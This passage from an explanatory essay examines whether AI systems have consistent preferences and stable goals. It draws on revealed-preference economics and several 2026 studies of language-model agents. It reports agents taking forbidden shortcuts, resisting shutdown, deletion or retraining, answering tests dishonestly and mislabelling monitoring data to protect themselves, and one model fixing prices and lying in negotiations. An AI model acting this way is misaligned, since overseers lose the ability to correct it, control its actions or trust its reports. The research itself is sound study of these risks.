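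The addiction theory fits far fewer households than GARP does, but it is the only one of the four whose difference is clearly above zero, and it gains about 0.07 bits. It does better because it includes an assumption about what smokers want, which makes it less useful to a forecaster who knows nothing about an agent's goals.

Random choice along the budget line is also a weak benchmark, because a random shopper might spend half its income on petrol one quarter and half on medicines the next, which no real household would do. For a more realistic comparison, some economists build their random shoppers from choices that real people made.

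Crawford and De Rock describe two further problems with household data. If all the prices or all the quantities are missing for even one good, any record can pass the test, because some set of missing values will always make it consistent. Also, a household often contains several people, whose joint purchases can be inconsistent even if each person is consistent, just as a company board's majority votes can form a cycle even if each member's preferences are consistent.

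### A Dutch experiment

Experimenters can avoid most of these problems by choosing the budgets themselves. Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, ran such an experiment with 1,182 adults from an online panel designed to represent the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands. Each participant made 25 decisions. In each one, they divided points between a blue account and a red account, knowing that the computer would then pick one account at random and pay out only the points in it.

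The exchange rate between the accounts changed at random from one decision to the next. In one round a participant might be able to put up to 100 points in the blue account or up to 50 in the red, or to mix the two by giving up two blue points for each red one. In another, the red account might have the higher maximum. At the end the computer picked one of the 25 rounds and paid a quarter of a euro for each point earned in it.

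Since few people are perfectly consistent, Choi and colleagues mainly used a score, also devised by Afriat, for how close each person came to consistency. It measures how far all the budgets would have to shrink before the violations disappeared, and a perfectly consistent person scores 1. The shopper with the rice and beans would score 0.6, because each basket would have cost 1.8 of the 3 coins available in the other week.

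The participants averaged 0.881, while 25,000 simulated people who chose at random averaged 0.659. About 45% of the participants scored above 0.95, a threshold the economist Hal Varian suggested for treating someone as roughly consistent. Almost 23% of the participants had no violations, while every simulated person had at least one.

Consistency is a demanding requirement when 25 budget lines often cross. If one random chooser in 25,000 would pass, knowing that a particular person was perfectly consistent would give a forecaster about 14.6 bits of information over the 25 choices. But only 23% of participants were perfectly consistent. A forecaster who gave the consistent patterns that total probability would gain about 2.6 bits on average, or a tenth of a bit per choice. Most of that gain would come in the later rounds, after the forecaster had seen the person's earlier choices.

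Consistency also revealed very little about what the participants wanted. A cautious person who splits the points equally, which guarantees the same payment whichever account the computer picks, can be perfectly consistent. So can a person who cares only about the average payment and puts everything in the cheaper account. Choi and colleagues found almost no correlation between a person's consistency and their attitude to risk.

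Some consistent behaviour is hard to justify under any attitude to risk. Twenty-nine participants almost always put all their points in the same account. A person who did so every time would score 1, because their choices would fit a preference for that account, even though half the time the other account would have offered a larger prize for the same chance of winning. To catch such cases, Choi and colleagues combined each person's record with a mirror image in which the two accounts were swapped. Anyone who treats equally likely accounts alike should still be consistent, but the average score fell from 0.881 to 0.733.

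Younger, richer and better-educated participants were more consistent on average. Households also tended to be wealthier if the person managing their money was more consistent. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with 15–19% more wealth, even among people with similar incomes and education. This fits the idea that inconsistency wastes resources. The waste is still small enough for people to live with, since the average participant scored well below 1.

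### Language models as choosers

Language models are convenient subjects because a researcher can put thousands of choices to one in an afternoon. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues asked models which of two described outcomes they preferred. The outcomes ranged from receiving a kayak to a 10% fall in global poverty. The researchers fitted a utility model to the answers and found that more capable models had more consistent and stronger preferences.

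A utility model of this kind allows for some randomness. One common version, the Bradley–Terry model, gives each option *i* a score *β*ᵢ and sets the probability of choosing *i* over *j* at

1/(1 + e^−(*β*ᵢ − *β*ⱼ)).

Two options with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. An option that scores one point more than the other has a 73% chance, and one that scores 3.5 points more has a 97% chance. A computer finds the scores that best fit a large set of choices. A good fit means that the choices form a fairly stable ranking.

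Mazeika and colleagues' models never had to live with their answers. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, therefore made 20 models from ten providers carry out whichever task they chose. One experiment used real questions from the website Quora, together with some synthetic ones. Another used professional tasks from GDPval, a benchmark covering 44 occupations, although the researchers cut off each response after the model had started work. (Whether a system works harder at tasks that it tends to choose is a separate question.)

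Wang and colleagues measured consistency by the probability that a model's choices among three random options formed a cycle. A model that chose at random would do this a quarter of the time, because two of the eight possible patterns are cycles, as with the pizza customer. On the Quora questions, more capable models had fewer cycles (a correlation of −0.67) and stronger preferences (0.51). This replicated Mazeika and colleagues' main findings with different options and with choices that had consequences.

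The replication was less secure for the professional tasks. Some models strongly favour the first or second option regardless of content. Because the experimenters shuffled the order, such a model can appear to prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. When Wang and colleagues left out the models with the strongest position biases, the correlation on Quora questions weakened slightly to −0.60. On the professional tasks, it shrank to −0.25 among the remaining 13 models, a result that could easily be chance. The trend on those tasks may therefore have come mostly from a few weak models whose choices depended too heavily on the order.

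Wang and colleagues prefer to keep the biased models in, because they consider the choices incoherent whatever the cause. This makes sense for measuring how closely a model resembles a rational agent. But a forecaster should treat a bias toward the first option differently from other causes of incoherence, because it makes a model easier to predict even though it makes its choices less consistent. If a model picks the first option 76% of the time, anyone who can see the order gains about 0.2 bits on each choice by predicting the first, without knowing what the model prefers.

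Wang and colleagues report that a concurrent study of revealed preferences by Yamin and colleagues found only moderate coherence within models. Results may differ partly because the studies use different menus of options. Even a rather erratic chooser will produce few preference cycles when choosing between clearly good and clearly bad options, but many when the options are nearly tied.

### Where the results depend on presentation

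In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had twelve models choose between investments, each described only by its expected return and its standard deviation, a measure of how widely the return might vary. For instance, one investment might offer 5% with a standard deviation of 10%, and another 12% with a standard deviation of 20%. The models had to answer with a single token, the unit of text a model produces at each step.

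Before producing a token, a language model gives every possible token a score, called a logit. If the scores for answers A and B are *u*ᴬ and *u*ᴮ, the odds of A against B are e^((*u*ᴬ − *u*ᴮ)/*τ*), where the temperature setting *τ* controls how random the output is. Buchanan and Foster point out that economists have long used the same formula for human choices, with utilities in place of the scores. Economists have to estimate these utilities from people's behaviour, but researchers can read a model's scores directly if its weights are published.

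The formula applies to any model that produces text this way, however odd its answers. Scores on a single menu will therefore always look like utilities, even if the model has no stable preferences. A better test is whether the scores stay the same when the menu changes in ways that don't matter.

By some measures, Buchanan and Foster's models were very consistent. They hardly ever chose an investment when another offered a higher return and lower risk, and their rankings were almost perfectly transitive. They were less consistent when the presentation changed. Moving an investment on the menu could change the score a model gave it, and adding a third investment that was plainly worse than one of the original two could change how strongly a model preferred one of them to the other.

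These shifts matter most when a model is nearly indifferent. Suppose the temperature is 1 and A scores 2 points higher than B, so the model chooses A 88% of the time. If a change in presentation reduces the difference by half a point, the model still chooses A 82% of the time. But if the difference was only 0.2 points, the same change lowers the chance of choosing A from 55% to 43%, and a forecaster who predicts A will be wrong more often than right.

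The near-perfect transitivity may be partly due to the simplicity of the options. An investment described by two numbers is easier to rank than a question about relationships or a task in estate management. Buchanan and Foster also required an immediate answer, and they compare the results to quick human intuition rather than careful thought. A model that reasons for several pages before choosing might behave differently.

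### Predicting from past choices

With this evidence, a forecaster can either assume that an agent is consistent and work out what that implies about its choices, or fit a utility function to the agent's past choices and use it to predict others. These two methods are easy to confuse. The second usually gives much better predictions, but it does so by learning what the agent wants.

Suppose a model values each of Buchanan and Foster's investments at its expected return minus *k* times the square of its standard deviation, where *k* measures the model's risk aversion. A consistent model chooses the 12% investment if *k* is below 2.33 and the 5% investment if it is above, so a forecaster who doesn't know *k* can't predict which one the model will choose.

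If the model chooses the 5% investment, the forecaster learns that *k* is at least 2.33. The forecaster can then predict the model's choice between two investments it has never seen, one offering 8% with a standard deviation of 15% and the other 11% with a standard deviation of 20%. The model will take the first, because it scores higher for any *k* above 1.71. But the forecast relies on the assumed formula as well as on consistency. A model could rank all four investments consistently, always prefer higher returns and lower risk, and still choose the 11% investment over the 8% one.

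Every model that Buchanan and Foster tested was averse to risk, which helps a forecaster a little. Some developers' models were more averse than others', so models could choose quite different portfolios from the same menu. To predict a particular model's choice, the forecaster would need to have seen it choose before, or at least to know who made it.

A fitted function can greatly improve predictions. In Wang and colleagues' Quora experiment, the fitted function typically implied a 97% chance that a model would choose its favourite type of question over its least favourite. A forecaster who knows the model's ranking gains about 0.8 of a possible 1 bit of information on that choice. One who knows only that the model has some consistent ranking gains nothing on the first choice, as with the pizza customer. The gain from knowing the ranking would be much smaller for two types near the middle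 of it.

Someone who had studied several of the 20 models could have made good guesses about how another would rank the types of question, because their rankings were similar, with a median correlation of about 0.79 between pairs of models. The models liked explaining concepts and avoided ethical judgements, product recommendations and questions where an honest answer would be unwelcome. They probably share these preferences because their training data and methods are similar, so this resembles Bostrom's route of inheritance more than a constraint on all possible minds. For professional tasks the correlations were lower, at about 0.5 to 0.6, and some pairs of models hardly agreed at all.

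It is harder to tell how far a fitted preference extends beyond the choices used to fit it. In one encouraging test, Wang and colleagues let the models write about anything they liked, then wrote questions that would call for similar answers. Nearly every model preferred these "leisure" questions to every kind of real question, so what the models wrote freely helped predict what they would choose. But the leisure questions were synthetic and the others were written by people. Because the models also tend to choose well-written questions, a difference in writing quality might explain part of the effect.

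Other behaviour changed with the setting. When the models were free to write essays, 84% of the essays were contemplative in tone, and many dealt with memory or attention. When they instead had free time with a web browser and a command line, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to draw mathematical patterns, while GPT 5.4 read astronomy news. A forecaster who had seen only the essays would have expected the models to behave much more alike than they did.

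Developers can also change a model's preferences. Buchanan and Foster trained one open model towards several chosen levels of risk aversion, and its choices afterwards closely matched those levels. The model could stay just as consistent after such training, but a forecaster still using the old value of *k* would make confident mistakes.

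## Whether a system's behaviour follows one stable goal

A model can rank outcomes consistently without doing anything to bring about the ones it ranks highest. Buchanan and Foster's models ranked investments almost perfectly, but nobody tested whether they would work to earn the returns. Arguments about survival and resources apply only to an agent that acts on its preferences over time, and consistency alone doesn't guarantee that.

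### Four assumptions about agency

Bostrom's argument for self-preservation starts with an agent whose final goal extends some way into the future. This argument and the others about useful means together rest on four assumptions.

| Assumption about the agent | Why the arguments need it | A case where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Its goals last | Resources gathered today help only if the agent still wants the same thing tomorrow | A system whose aims change with each new prompt |
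| It cares about later outcomes | An agent that cares only about its present action gains nothing by surviving it | Shah's twitching robot |
| It is one decision-maker | Parts with different goals can undo each other's work | A company board whose majority votes form a cycle |
| It is good at finding means | It has to see that shutdown would stop it and know how to prevent this | DQN, which never leaves the first room of Montezuma's Revenge |

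Omohundro's chess machine needs all four to resist being turned off. Arguments from selection need none of them, so they can apply even to bacteria. Coherence arguments are meant to show that a capable agent will behave like a single decision-maker, so they can't use that as a premise.

If each of the four assumptions has an independent 80% chance of holding, the chance that all four hold is about 41%. The true figure could be higher, because a system with lasting goals may also be more likely to care about later outcomes. If one assumption fails, the system might still avoid shutdown, perhaps because it imitates people who would, but the argument from useful means would no longer be a reason to expect it.

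### Preferences that do not work as incentives

If a language model has goals in the ordinary sense, we might expect it to work harder when success would bring about something it prefers. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tested this with seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. Each model first chose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving people in one country or another from a terminal illness. Other pairs concerned religions, animal species and government policies. Utilities fitted to some of these choices predicted 94.4% of the held-out choices.

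The models then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals and reports on technical failures, and translated Chinese texts into English. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. For each comparison, the model wrote two entries, one for an outcome in the top third of its own ranking and one for an outcome in the bottom third. Three other language models judged which entry was better, without being told what the sponsor had promised.

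The entry written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, excluding ties (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%). None of the 28 model-task combinations showed a reliable improvement. Other changes to the prompt had much larger effects.

| Difference between the two prompts | How often the first version won | Gain from knowing which version was which (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| A preferred outcome or a less preferred one | 51.2% | 0.0004 |
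| An appeal for effort or no appeal | 76.8% | 0.22 |
| "World-class" or merely "skilled" at the task | 61.2% | 0.04 |
| A harmful outcome or no stated outcome | 40.5% | 0.03 |

By comparison, a forecaster who correctly predicts 94.4% of a model's choices between outcomes gains about 0.69 bits of information per choice. The same utilities therefore help a great deal in predicting what a model will choose, but hardly at all in predicting how well it will write.

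The null result is fairly strong evidence that incentives of this kind have little effect on the quality of these models' writing. The models had room to improve, since the appeals for effort improved their work, and the judges could tell better entries from worse ones. Larger differences in utility didn't produce larger differences in quality, and even the prospect of saving 1,000 lives produced no better writing than a competition with nothing at stake. Letting the models reason before writing essays made no difference either.

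The reason the incentives failed is less clear. The models may have doubted that any sponsor existed. They did worse work for harmful causes, which suggests that the promised outcome had some effect, but training to avoid harmful requests could produce the same response without any belief about the sponsor. Many people also write no better for a client who shares their favourite charity, even though they would choose that charity for their own donations.

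A model's preferences may still affect some of its behaviour. Zhou and Ackerman cite work by Slama and colleagues, who found that models' preferences predicted their advice about donations and which requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on task performance. Zhou and Ackerman's own experiment also used preferences that developers had probably not tried to instil, and it did not include the latest frontier models. A forecaster could therefore expect a model that dislikes shutdown to choose against it when offered a choice, but the preference alone is weak evidence that the model will work to avoid shutdown.

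### Systematic and random errors

Random variation could also stop a system from pursuing one goal. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether the failures of AI models look more like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal or like accidents. They gave a model the same task at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the correct one. Variance measures how widely the results scatter around their own average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

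error-incoherence = variance / error.

It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake, and 1 if its mistakes cancel out on average.

Suppose two delivery drones are meant to land on a mark. Drone A lands 4 metres east of the mark on half its flights and 6 metres east on the other half. Drone B lands 6 metres east or 4 metres west, equally often. Both drones miss by 4 metres half the time and by 6 metres the other half, so they have the same average squared error, 26 square metres.

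| | Drone A | Drone B |
|---|---|---|
| Average landing place | 5 metres east | 1 metre east |
| Bias² | 25 | 1 |
| Variance | 1 | 25 |
| Total error | 26 | 26 |
| Error-incoherence | 4% | 96% |

Drone A behaves as though it were aiming at a spot 5 metres from the mark. Someone who has watched it can be certain that it will land east of the mark, a gain of one bit over even odds, but the same forecast gains nothing for drone B.

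In the summer of 2025, Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about safety. (For multiple-choice questions, they used a version of the formula that uses probabilities instead of distances.) On all these tasks, error-incoherence was higher for questions on which the models reasoned longer or took more actions.

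Harder questions usually take more reasoning, so difficulty might explain this pattern. To check, the researchers split the attempts at each question into a longer half and a shorter half. The longer attempts were about as accurate, but their errors were considerably more incoherent. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests instead that a short argument may support only one or two of the possible answers to a question, while longer arguments can make more of them seem plausible. If so, the result would reflect the questions more than the models.

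Model size had less consistent effects. In the Qwen3 family, larger models made fewer errors overall. Their remaining errors were less incoherent on easy questions, but on the hardest questions error-incoherence stayed level or rose slightly, and the trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small models to imitate a procedure that steps towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these models grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, which suggests that they learned the correct target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

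In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (2026), the blogger RobertM objects that variance can make up a larger share of the error even as the total error falls. Suppose engineers improve drone A until it lands 1 metre east or 1 metre west of the mark, equally often. Its total error falls from 26 to 1, while its error-incoherence rises from 4% to 100%. Most people would say the improved drone pursues its goal much better. RobertM also points out that in another family of models, Gemma 3, error-incoherence fell as the models got larger on four of five groups of questions.

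One of the researchers replied in the comments on the post that the measure is meant to describe what a model's failures look like, not how often it fails. On this view, if a powerful model sometimes pursues the wrong goal, it is better for that goal to vary from one attempt to the next. Hägele and colleagues revised their online summary to clarify the definition, and they now describe the relation between intelligence and error-incoherence there as "inconsistent". Another critic argues in *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* that the measure combines failures that have different causes and need different remedies.

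The measure is also weak evidence about goals. A student who guesses at random on the hardest exam questions may still badly want to pass. Calculating bias requires knowing the correct result, so the researchers tested tasks with clear answers, which may not bring out a hidden or open-ended goal. Hägele and colleagues expect that if developers reward the wrong thing, a highly capable model's remaining errors will come mostly from pursuing it. Someone who knew how such a model was trained could predict its behaviour.

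### How fully a model pursues a given goal

Errors can also come from a lack of ability, so a model that fails a task may have been trying as hard as it could. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore compare a model's performance with what it could have achieved by using all its relevant abilities. Their measure is

goal-directedness = (actual score − score from random choices) / (score from full use of abilities − score from random choices).

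For example, suppose a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Random choices would give an average height of 15 cm, and the model could reach 18 cm if it measured the blocks as carefully as it can. If its towers average 17 cm, its goal-directedness is 2/3. A less able model that could reach only 16 cm, and does, would score 1.

Everitt and colleagues estimated these abilities by testing each part of a task separately. In one part, models could measure a block any number of times, but each measurement contained some random error. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and then started building without taking more.

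Most of the eight models, all from 2025 or earlier, fell short of full goal-directedness. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped a little, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made it do worse. The models ranked in roughly the same order on four tasks and on a test of how often they would rebuild a tower that kept falling down. A forecaster who has seen a model work on one task may therefore be able to predict how persistent it will be on another. But Everitt and colleagues tested only goals stated in the prompt. A low score could mean that a model was also pursuing something else, such as finishing quickly, just as people balance a task against the energy it takes.

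In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model can tell useful means from useless ones. They asked GPT-OSS-20B to move through a grid to a goal square. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When they removed the door and left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its mistaken moves were towards the key.

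In another grid, two equally short routes led to the goal, and one had a useless key on it. The model picked up the key in 67% of runs and reached the goal slightly less often than when there was no key. An agent that fetched keys only to open doors would have ignored it. The model seems to have associated keys with success strongly enough to collect a useless one. If other systems behave similarly, some will gather resources even when these don't help, and a forecaster who expects only efficient behaviour won't predict this.

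The researchers also trained small programs called probes to read information from the model's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map of the grid, with approximate positions for the agent and the goal, and some of the model's planned moves. The model's actions broadly fitted this map, so some moves that look aimless may make sense given where the map places the agent and the goal. Knowing an agent's goal would not be enough to predict such moves.

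### Language models as authors of characters

All these tests treat the language model as the agent. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) draws on earlier writers to set out in detail an alternative view, in which the model is more like an author and the AI assistant is one of its characters. Developers first train a model to predict text, and to predict a story well it has to keep track of what the characters want and believe. Later training, called post-training, refines one character, the helpful Assistant.

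On this account, the Assistant's motives come from people and fictional characters in the training text, and post-training adjusts them. When researchers began a response for Claude Opus 4 with words about hiding a secret goal, the model went on to name paperclips. Marks and colleagues think it very unlikely that post-training rewarded an interest in paperclips. But stories and essays about dangerous AI often mention paperclips, so an author completing the scene might well choose them.

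The account also leads to different predictions about training. Researchers have found that training a model to write insecure code when no one asked for it can lead it to express a wish to harm people, even in unrelated conversations. We wouldn't expect this if training had simply added a goal of writing insecure code. Marks and colleagues instead consider what sort of character would write such code unasked, and a malicious one might. The model doesn't become broadly hostile when the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code, since a helpful character would also write it.

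Some evidence from inside the models suggests that post-training adjusts traits a model has already learned. A persona vector is a pattern of internal activity linked to a character trait, such as malice or flattery, and strengthening the pattern can make a model show more of the trait. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found such patterns in the model OLMo-3 within the first 0.22% of its initial training, and they remained largely effective after post-training. The study covered only four traits, so other motives could have a different origin.

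Suppose a developer tells a model that an exact copy will take over its work. An agent that wants to survive only for the sake of the work has no reason to object. A model playing a character might object anyway, because people in stories often fear being replaced. The developer could reduce that reaction by changing the stories in the training data. Marks and colleagues cite Tice and colleagues, who found that adding descriptions of well-behaved AI to the initial training data made the assistant behave better. Marks and colleagues also note that few fictional characters are comfortable with being turned off, so developers may have to write characters who are.

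The character account can therefore support more detailed forecasts than a list of useful means, but only for systems that learned from human writing. It resembles Bostrom's route of inheritance, except that the system inherits from a large body of human writing instead of a single human brain. It would be little help in predicting the behaviour of an extraterrestrial, or of a machine that learned chess entirely by playing against itself.

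Zhou and Ackerman's results only partly fit the account. Calling a model a world-class essayist, which tells it which character to write, improved its essays. But a human-like character might also be expected to try harder for a cause it strongly preferred, and the models did not.

Another experiment suggests that a model's preferences can affect text it writes outside the Assistant's turns. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was tossing a coin to choose a task. Heads meant a probability puzzle, which the model likes, and tails meant planning to poison a city's water supply. The model continued the message with heads 88% of the time and tails 1% of the time. Across many such messages, it tended to favour the task it preferred, while the version from before post-training gave roughly even odds. A model that was only predicting the user's next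 word would not be expected to favour either result.

One possible explanation is that the model as a whole has goals of its own and only plays the Assistant. Another is that the model has no goals apart from those of its characters, but post-training has blurred the boundary between the Assistant and the rest of the text. Marks and colleagues also describe an intermediate possibility, in which a simple mechanism selects characters. For example, if developers rewarded a model for keeping users engaged, it might learn to switch to whichever character held users' attention. The system would then pursue engagement even if none of its characters wanted it.

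### More training on tasks

These findings come from particular models, and further training could make later ones more goal-directed. Systems that started with no knowledge of human games have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level through reinforcement learning alone, so their pursuit of victory can't have come from characters in text. Marks and colleagues accept that much longer post-training could produce similar goal-seeking in language models. They did not notice the character account becoming less useful during 2025, when developers greatly increased post-training, but they think it could become less useful in future.

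Developers also have a commercial reason to train models that can complete long projects. RobertM argues that this amounts to trying to build coherent optimisers, however today's models fail. The researcher from the Hot Mess team replies that training on long tasks pushes models to fail less often, but doesn't directly push them to fail in a consistent way.

For many forecasts, how often a model fails matters more than whether its failures are random or systematic. If a model's chance of completing a project rises from 50% to 95%, a calibrated forecast of whether it will succeed improves from no better than a coin flip to 0.71 bits better on average, even if the remaining failures are completely random. A model that reliably completes projects must also be reasonably good at finding ways to complete them.

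A system's goal can come from the user. In a simulation that Marks and colleagues describe, Claude Opus 4.6 was told to run a business for maximum profit, and it agreed with other sellers to fix prices and lied in negotiations. This behaviour was goal-directed, whether we attribute it to a character or to the whole model, but it doesn't show that the model would seek profit after the simulation ended. Arguments about survival and resources can therefore apply to a system that has a goal only during a task, but we would then expect it to prepare for that task and not for a distant future.

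### Which unit would preserve itself

A person who wants to survive normally has one body to protect. Bostrom points out that a software agent that can copy itself or move between machines may have little reason to preserve any particular machine or copy. If it has a final goal, it may care more that some agent keeps pursuing that goal. He suggests that for some purposes we might count such agents by their final values instead of by their bodies, memories or personalities, and call them "teleological threads".

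Language models already raise this problem. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) discusses which part of a language model system, if any, we should regard as a mind. Different servers, perhaps in different states, may process successive messages in one conversation, and one processor may handle many conversations at once. So no machine or group of machines corresponds neatly to the assistant a user talks to.

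The candidates differ in what would count as their end, and therefore in what they would do if they tried to prevent it.

| Possible unit | What would end it | How it might try to preserve itself |
|---|---|---|
| The model, defined by its weights | Deleting the weights or training them further | Copy the weights or resist training |
| One machine running the model | Turning off that machine | Keep that machine running |
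| The model running in one conversation | Closing the conversation or switching to another model | Prolong the conversation and resist a switch |
| The conversation, whichever model continues it | Closing the conversation | Prolong the conversation |
| The character | Changing its traits | Protect its traits, perhaps by moving to another model |

The philosopher Jonathan Birch doubts that any of these candidates persists as a mind. A language model repeats its calculation for every token, and Birch argues that little besides the transcript connects one calculation with the next. Beckmann and Butlin reply that models also reuse stored results from earlier calculations. In Llama 3 70B, the prediction at the 101st token can draw on 64,000 separate channels from earlier tokens. Beckmann and Butlin think this reuse makes the model running in one conversation a strong candidate for a persisting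 mind. They also defend two candidates based on characters, one confined to a single conversation and the other spanning many conversations with the same model.

These channels could carry a plan from one part of a conversation to another, but they don't show that the system wants the conversation to continue. Nothing in the table shows that a system would try to preserve any of these units either. Whether a system has an instrumental reason to survive depends on what would happen to its goal if it didn't. A coding assistant that cares only about finishing a program can accept the end of a conversation if another copy receives its notes. It would have more reason to object to training that made future copies abandon the program, even if the same machines kept running.

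Suppose a system can prevent only one of three events: the end of its current conversation, further training of its weights, or the shutdown of the machine it is running on. A forecaster might be certain that the system will try to preserve itself but have no idea what it would treat as itself. The forecaster would then have to give each event a one-third chance of being the one the system prevents, so knowing the goal would provide none of the 1.6 bits needed to predict the choice.

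## Experiments on self-preservation and resource-taking in AI agents

An experimenter can settle some of these uncertainties in advance by choosing an agent's task and the threat it faces. Several teams did so in 2026, mostly with language models that could run commands or use other software tools. Such experiments can test three predictions of the argument for convergent means. Agents should protect themselves or take extra resources when doing so helps with their task. They should stop when it no longer helps. Because the argument starts from an agent's situation, different capable agents in the same situation should behave similarly.

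### Useful and useless shortcuts

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested ten language models on seven office jobs in simulated computer systems. Each job had an official procedure and a shortcut. In one job, a team was about to run out of cloud-computing credits. The agent could reduce the team's usage and request more credits, or it could take credits from another team, which company policy normally allowed only with the finance department's approval. Other shortcuts would have kept a machine running past its scheduled shutdown or let the agent use a more privileged account.

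Each model tried every job three times under each of eight conditions, for a total of 1,680 runs. Software checked whether the agent had used the shortcut, so the result didn't depend on the agent's own account of its reasons. Agents used the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1%. The table breaks these runs down by condition, using the researchers' reported totals and differences.

| Condition | Runs with a shortcut (of 210) |
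|---|---|
| Baseline: shortcut forbidden but useful, official procedure open | 4 |
| Baseline, with monitoring | 6 |
| Baseline, with vague rules | 14 |
| Baseline, with success described as critical | 4 |
| Success critical and the agent's existence at stake | 3 |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 17 |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 |
| Shortcut forbidden but useful, official procedure blocked | 37 |

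The two conditions that permitted a shortcut are the most relevant to the theory. Agents used the shortcut in 17 runs when it helped with the job and in only one when it didn't. Both conditions allowed the shortcut equally, so agents weren't taking it just because they were allowed to.

Agents ignored a useful and permitted shortcut in 193 of 210 runs. When the official procedure was open, they finished the job 98.9% of the time, so they had little to gain from the shortcut. This fits Sharadin's view that an act promotes a goal only in comparison with a specific alternative. When the researchers blocked the official procedure, the alternative to the shortcut was failure, and use of the shortcut rose by 15.7 percentage points over the baseline. Most agents still left the job unfinished, although some may not have been able to make the shortcut work.

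Telling agents that success was critical made no difference. An agent that cared only about the job would have no reason to behave differently, since doubling all its utilities leaves its choices unchanged. But if an agent was weighing the job against the rules, making the job more important should sometimes have led it to choose the job over the rules. The baseline had only four cases, so the experiment could have missed a small effect.

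Judging from the records, the agents were mostly trying to finish their work. On review, 83 of the 86 cases were confirmed as shortcuts taken to get the job done, and in 74 of those the agent had tried the official procedure first. The researchers found no coherent planning against users. In a follow-up with two Gemini models on the three jobs with the most cases, the agents took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs when the official procedure was blocked. That fell to 4 of 18 when they could instead report that the job was blocked and have that report accepted.

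These results support a modest version of the theory, in which an agent sometimes breaks rules because doing so helps with its assigned task. As Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues point out, they don't establish that agents with very different final goals would converge on the same means. The results fit poorly with the prediction that agents would behave alike. Two Gemini models produced 66.3% of the cases, using shortcuts in about 17% of their runs, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never used one in 168 runs each.

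### Decisions about the agent's own future

In most of those jobs, the agent's own survival wasn't at stake. For *SURVAIVAL*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) built 142 scenarios in which a simulated person asks an agent to make a decision about itself. In one, an agent working in a hospital pharmacy must report a fault in its own dose checks, knowing the report will get it deactivated. The researchers counted any behaviour that prevented, delayed or reversed the agent's shutdown, replacement, restriction or retraining as self-preservation, whatever the reason. A language model rated each conversation, and fixed rules checked whether the agent had carried out the step the person needed.

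Fifteen models showed self-preservation in 26.4% of 6,944 episodes, and in 70% of those episodes the person didn't get the outcome they needed. Self-preservation rates ranged from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

For twelve of the scenarios, Zhang and colleagues identified eight pressures towards self-preservation and relaxed them one at a time. With all eight in place, agents blocked the desired outcome through self-preservation in 24% of episodes. This fell to 12% when they faced a restriction instead of permanent deletion, and to about 16% when someone or something else could do the work. Both changes fit the theory, because an agent has less reason to protect itself if it can go on working or if the work will get done anyway. However, an agent that cared only about the work should also give way to a better successor, but offering one had no statistically significant effect.

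The threat of deletion affected the pharmacy agent's behaviour, whereas a threat to the agent's existence made no difference in the office jobs. An office agent could respond only by taking a shortcut, while the pharmacy agent could protect itself just by delaying a report.

Four matched comparisons help show what the agents were protecting. In each, the agent faced the same decision, but the loss fell on someone or something else.

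| Decision | One version | Other version |
|---|---|---|
| Take a knowledge test honestly | A high score leads to the agent's deletion: 24% show self-preservation | The score changes nothing: 5% |
| Label data for a monitoring system honestly | The system will monitor the agent: 21% | It will monitor another agent or a person: 7% |
| Delete the agent and its memory | The memory holds a clinic's only copy of some notes: 54% | It holds no such notes: 10% |
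| Apply a cost-cutting rule | The rule removes an ordinary tool: 64% | The rule removes the agent: 51% |

In the first two rows, agents behaved worse when their own future depended on the result. The clinic's notes made agents much more reluctant to delete themselves, but this reluctance protected the clinic. In the last row, agents defended an ordinary tool at least as often as they defended themselves (the difference could be due to chance). This comparison suggests that many agents are simply reluctant to remove something that works. A researcher who tested only the version that put the agent at risk might have taken the 51% as evidence of a drive to survive.

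The clearest result on resources is that agents resisted giving up access or computing power in 69% of episodes, a higher rate than for any other type of decision. All 15 models did so at least sometimes. Resistance to shutdown ranked near the middle. However, keeping existing resources isn't the same as acquiring new ones, and some types of decision had only two scenarios.

### The same upgrade from two sides

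Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) tested models for self-preservation in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*. They showed a model the test scores of two AI systems, a deployed one and a slightly better candidate to replace it, and asked whether to make the switch. The model answered once as the deployed system and once as the candidate. They did not ask models about self-preservation or give them anything to sabotage.

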